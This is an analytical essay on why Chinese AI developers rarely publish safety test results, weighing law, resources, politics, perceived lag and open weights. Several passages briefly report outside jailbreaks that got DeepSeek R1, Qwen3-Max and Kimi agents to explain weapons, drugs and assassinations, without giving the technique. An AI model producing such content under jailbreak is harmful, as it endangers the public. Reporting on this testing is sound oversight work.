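SemiAnalysis emphasizes the law. It found that Beijing's binding rules don't require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities or to publish such assessments, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

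The lack of a legal duty can't fully explain why results go unpublished, because OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 in 2025, before California's law took effect. Moonshot also published cyber scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, though no law or pledge required it to. If China passed a law requiring publication, companies that published detailed results within days would almost certainly have had them already, while companies that stopped releasing models for three months probably wouldn't have.

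The filing explanation further implies that somebody in government has the results. The Future of Life Institute advised its reviewers that the scarcity of voluntary commitments in China may partly reflect different regulatory expectations and channels. Z.ai's answers fit this. The company says it has a 24-hour communication protocol and points of contact with government agencies for specific risk areas. It also appears to have a written policy of notifying only the regulator, not the public, when a model exceeds its limit for unacceptable risk.

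However, there is little sign that regulators ask for the results of dangerous-capability tests, which matter most here. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin, Triolo and colleagues that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with comparatively little attention to weapons (*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Triolo found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab, perhaps the country's most capable tester, could demand access to companies' models before release. Filing with regulators is therefore a convincing explanation for unpublished results from content tests, but a weak one for dangerous-capability tests.

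#### Small teams and fast releases

Several people at the conference blamed American chip restrictions, telling Graylin that they leave Chinese labs with less computing power for testing and evaluation, and that labs short of resources are more likely to cut corners. Z.ai's staffing gives this some support, as its Safety Center has ten or more technical employees, who work on immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks.

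The people who blamed the missing safety results on a shortage of staff or chips also wanted the chip restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are rich enough to test their main models however scarce chips are, and running a public safety benchmark takes far less computing power than training the model. A shortage is a much better explanation for not testing than for not publishing, because a small team that has run a test can add the score to a model card in an afternoon.

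ByteDance's new alignment and preparedness department should provide a good test of whether a lack of resources was the main reason the company hasn't published safety results for its Doubao models. If it was, results should start to appear as the department grows. If ByteDance still publishes nothing once the department is fully staffed, something else is stopping it.

#### Political and commercial sensitivity

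Sarah Sun, who runs the Singapore nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, gives a different reason. According to Chang and Hsiao, she said that American companies publish risk reports partly because it helps them raise money. She said Chinese companies avoid publicizing risks because a model that looks risky has trouble winning acceptance from regulators and investors.

If Sun is right, a document that reassures investors in San Francisco could alarm investors in Hangzhou. The pressure not to publish may be especially strong on DeepSeek, which Graylin and colleagues describe as partly state-owned and valued largely for its brand as a national champion.

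However, Chinese companies have published bad news about their own models. DeepSeek's researchers reported unflattering results for R1 in *Nature*, and the company later paid for an outside assessment that found faults in V4-Pro. Companies may have become less nervous about disclosure after Xi Jinping spoke about AI safety at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, in terms that Triolo calls groundbreaking. Z.ai, Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek all disclosed more in the following months. But the government was preparing export controls at the same time, so the timing doesn't show that Xi's speech caused the change.

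#### The belief that Chinese models trail the frontier

Some Chinese developers think their models are too weak to be very dangerous. Moonshot's technicians said this to foreign visitors when discussing superintelligence. *Risk and reward*, an opinion column in DT Next, considers a more cynical explanation, that China uses open models to undercut American companies and lets Washington worry about the risks of the most advanced ones. It concludes that the Chinese may sincerely be less worried.

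The belief has some basis. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that benchmarks of general ability always show China months behind. According to *AI Safety in China*, CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

A lag in general ability is still a poor reason to skip a particular test. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that GLM-5.2 could match the agentic abilities of models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts that in July, Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 within a day at the top of a well-known leaderboard for building web interfaces. These results don't show that the models were dangerous, but they do show how quickly a developer's assumption that it trails can become outdated. A developer also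 can't be confident that its model trails in a dangerous ability without measuring that ability.

Of the six explanations, this one best fits the pattern of recent disclosures. Z.ai and Moonshot both published cyber results at launch for models that were strong at hacking. Neither company published comparable results on biology, where Chinese models had attracted less attention. This pattern isn't conclusive evidence, because high cyber scores are also good publicity.

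### Open weights as a substitute for disclosure

Chinese developers could plausibly defend not publishing safety results on the grounds that outsiders can test their open models, though none seems to have done so publicly. For example, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks, including private ones that DeepSeek couldn't have prepared for. An outsider with no stake in a model's success may also be more honest about its faults than the company that built it.

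Outside testing can change what a developer does. Mint reports that Moonshot began a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons.

The main problem is timing. CAISI's report on R1 came out about eight months after anyone could download the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, points out that developers can't recall open weights. A test done after the weights are public can therefore only warn people, whereas a developer's own test can stop a release. The American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in the days before its weights came out, so outsiders can work faster, but only if the developer leaves them some time.

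Outsiders are also likely to test a famous flagship model and ignore its less popular variants. Triolo adds that serious evaluation requires access to a model's checkpoints (versions saved during training), its internal activity and the systems used to train and run it. Anyone with the weights can study the internal activity, but the developer keeps the earlier checkpoints and training records.

Finally, finding a fault doesn't fix it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an outside evaluation that found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind American models in ability but far behind in safety. By then, people already had copies of the model on their own computers, where Z.ai couldn't enforce any safeguard.

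If Chinese developers were relying on outsiders, they would take more care to publish results for closed models, whose weights nobody else can examine. Alibaba did the opposite when it launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model without a technical report or model card. SemiAnalysis could use its existing data to check whether Alibaba is typical.

### Two separate complaints

When a company publishes no test results, critics often combine the complaint that it didn't test its model with the complaint that it broke a promise to be open. The Future of Life Institute gave Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai an F for risk assessment, a category meant to cover the assessments companies carry out, not their stated commitments. But the institute acknowledged that poor transparency is difficult to distinguish from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. A company that tested thoroughly but published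 nothing could therefore have received the same F as one that did no testing.

A lack of published results does not show that a lab skipped testing. That takes other evidence, such as dated internal records, testimony from staff, or a fault that any reasonable test would have caught. Such a fault is less decisive than it sounds. In 2025 the China Media Project got R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives, using a simple trick that people had tried on ChatGPT three years earlier and that OpenAI had long since blocked.

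DeepSeek had tested for vulnerability to jailbreaks, at least by the time its technical paper appeared. In the paper, it reported a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models and said that its risk-control system dealt with the problem. The China Media Project's tests on DeepSeek's website suggest that the system didn't work well enough, and DeepSeek deserves criticism for that rather than for failing to test.

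A critic can make the second complaint without inferring what happened inside the company, just by reading the pledge carefully and searching thoroughly for what the company promised to publish.

Under the Seoul Commitments, Z.ai should have published a safety framework by February 2025. In its answers for the 2026 index, it confirmed that it had not yet published one, which settles an earlier disagreement among reviewers and means that Z.ai broke its promise of transparency. But in the same answers, it said that it had run safety evaluations on the model it released, and its failure to publish does not show that this is false.
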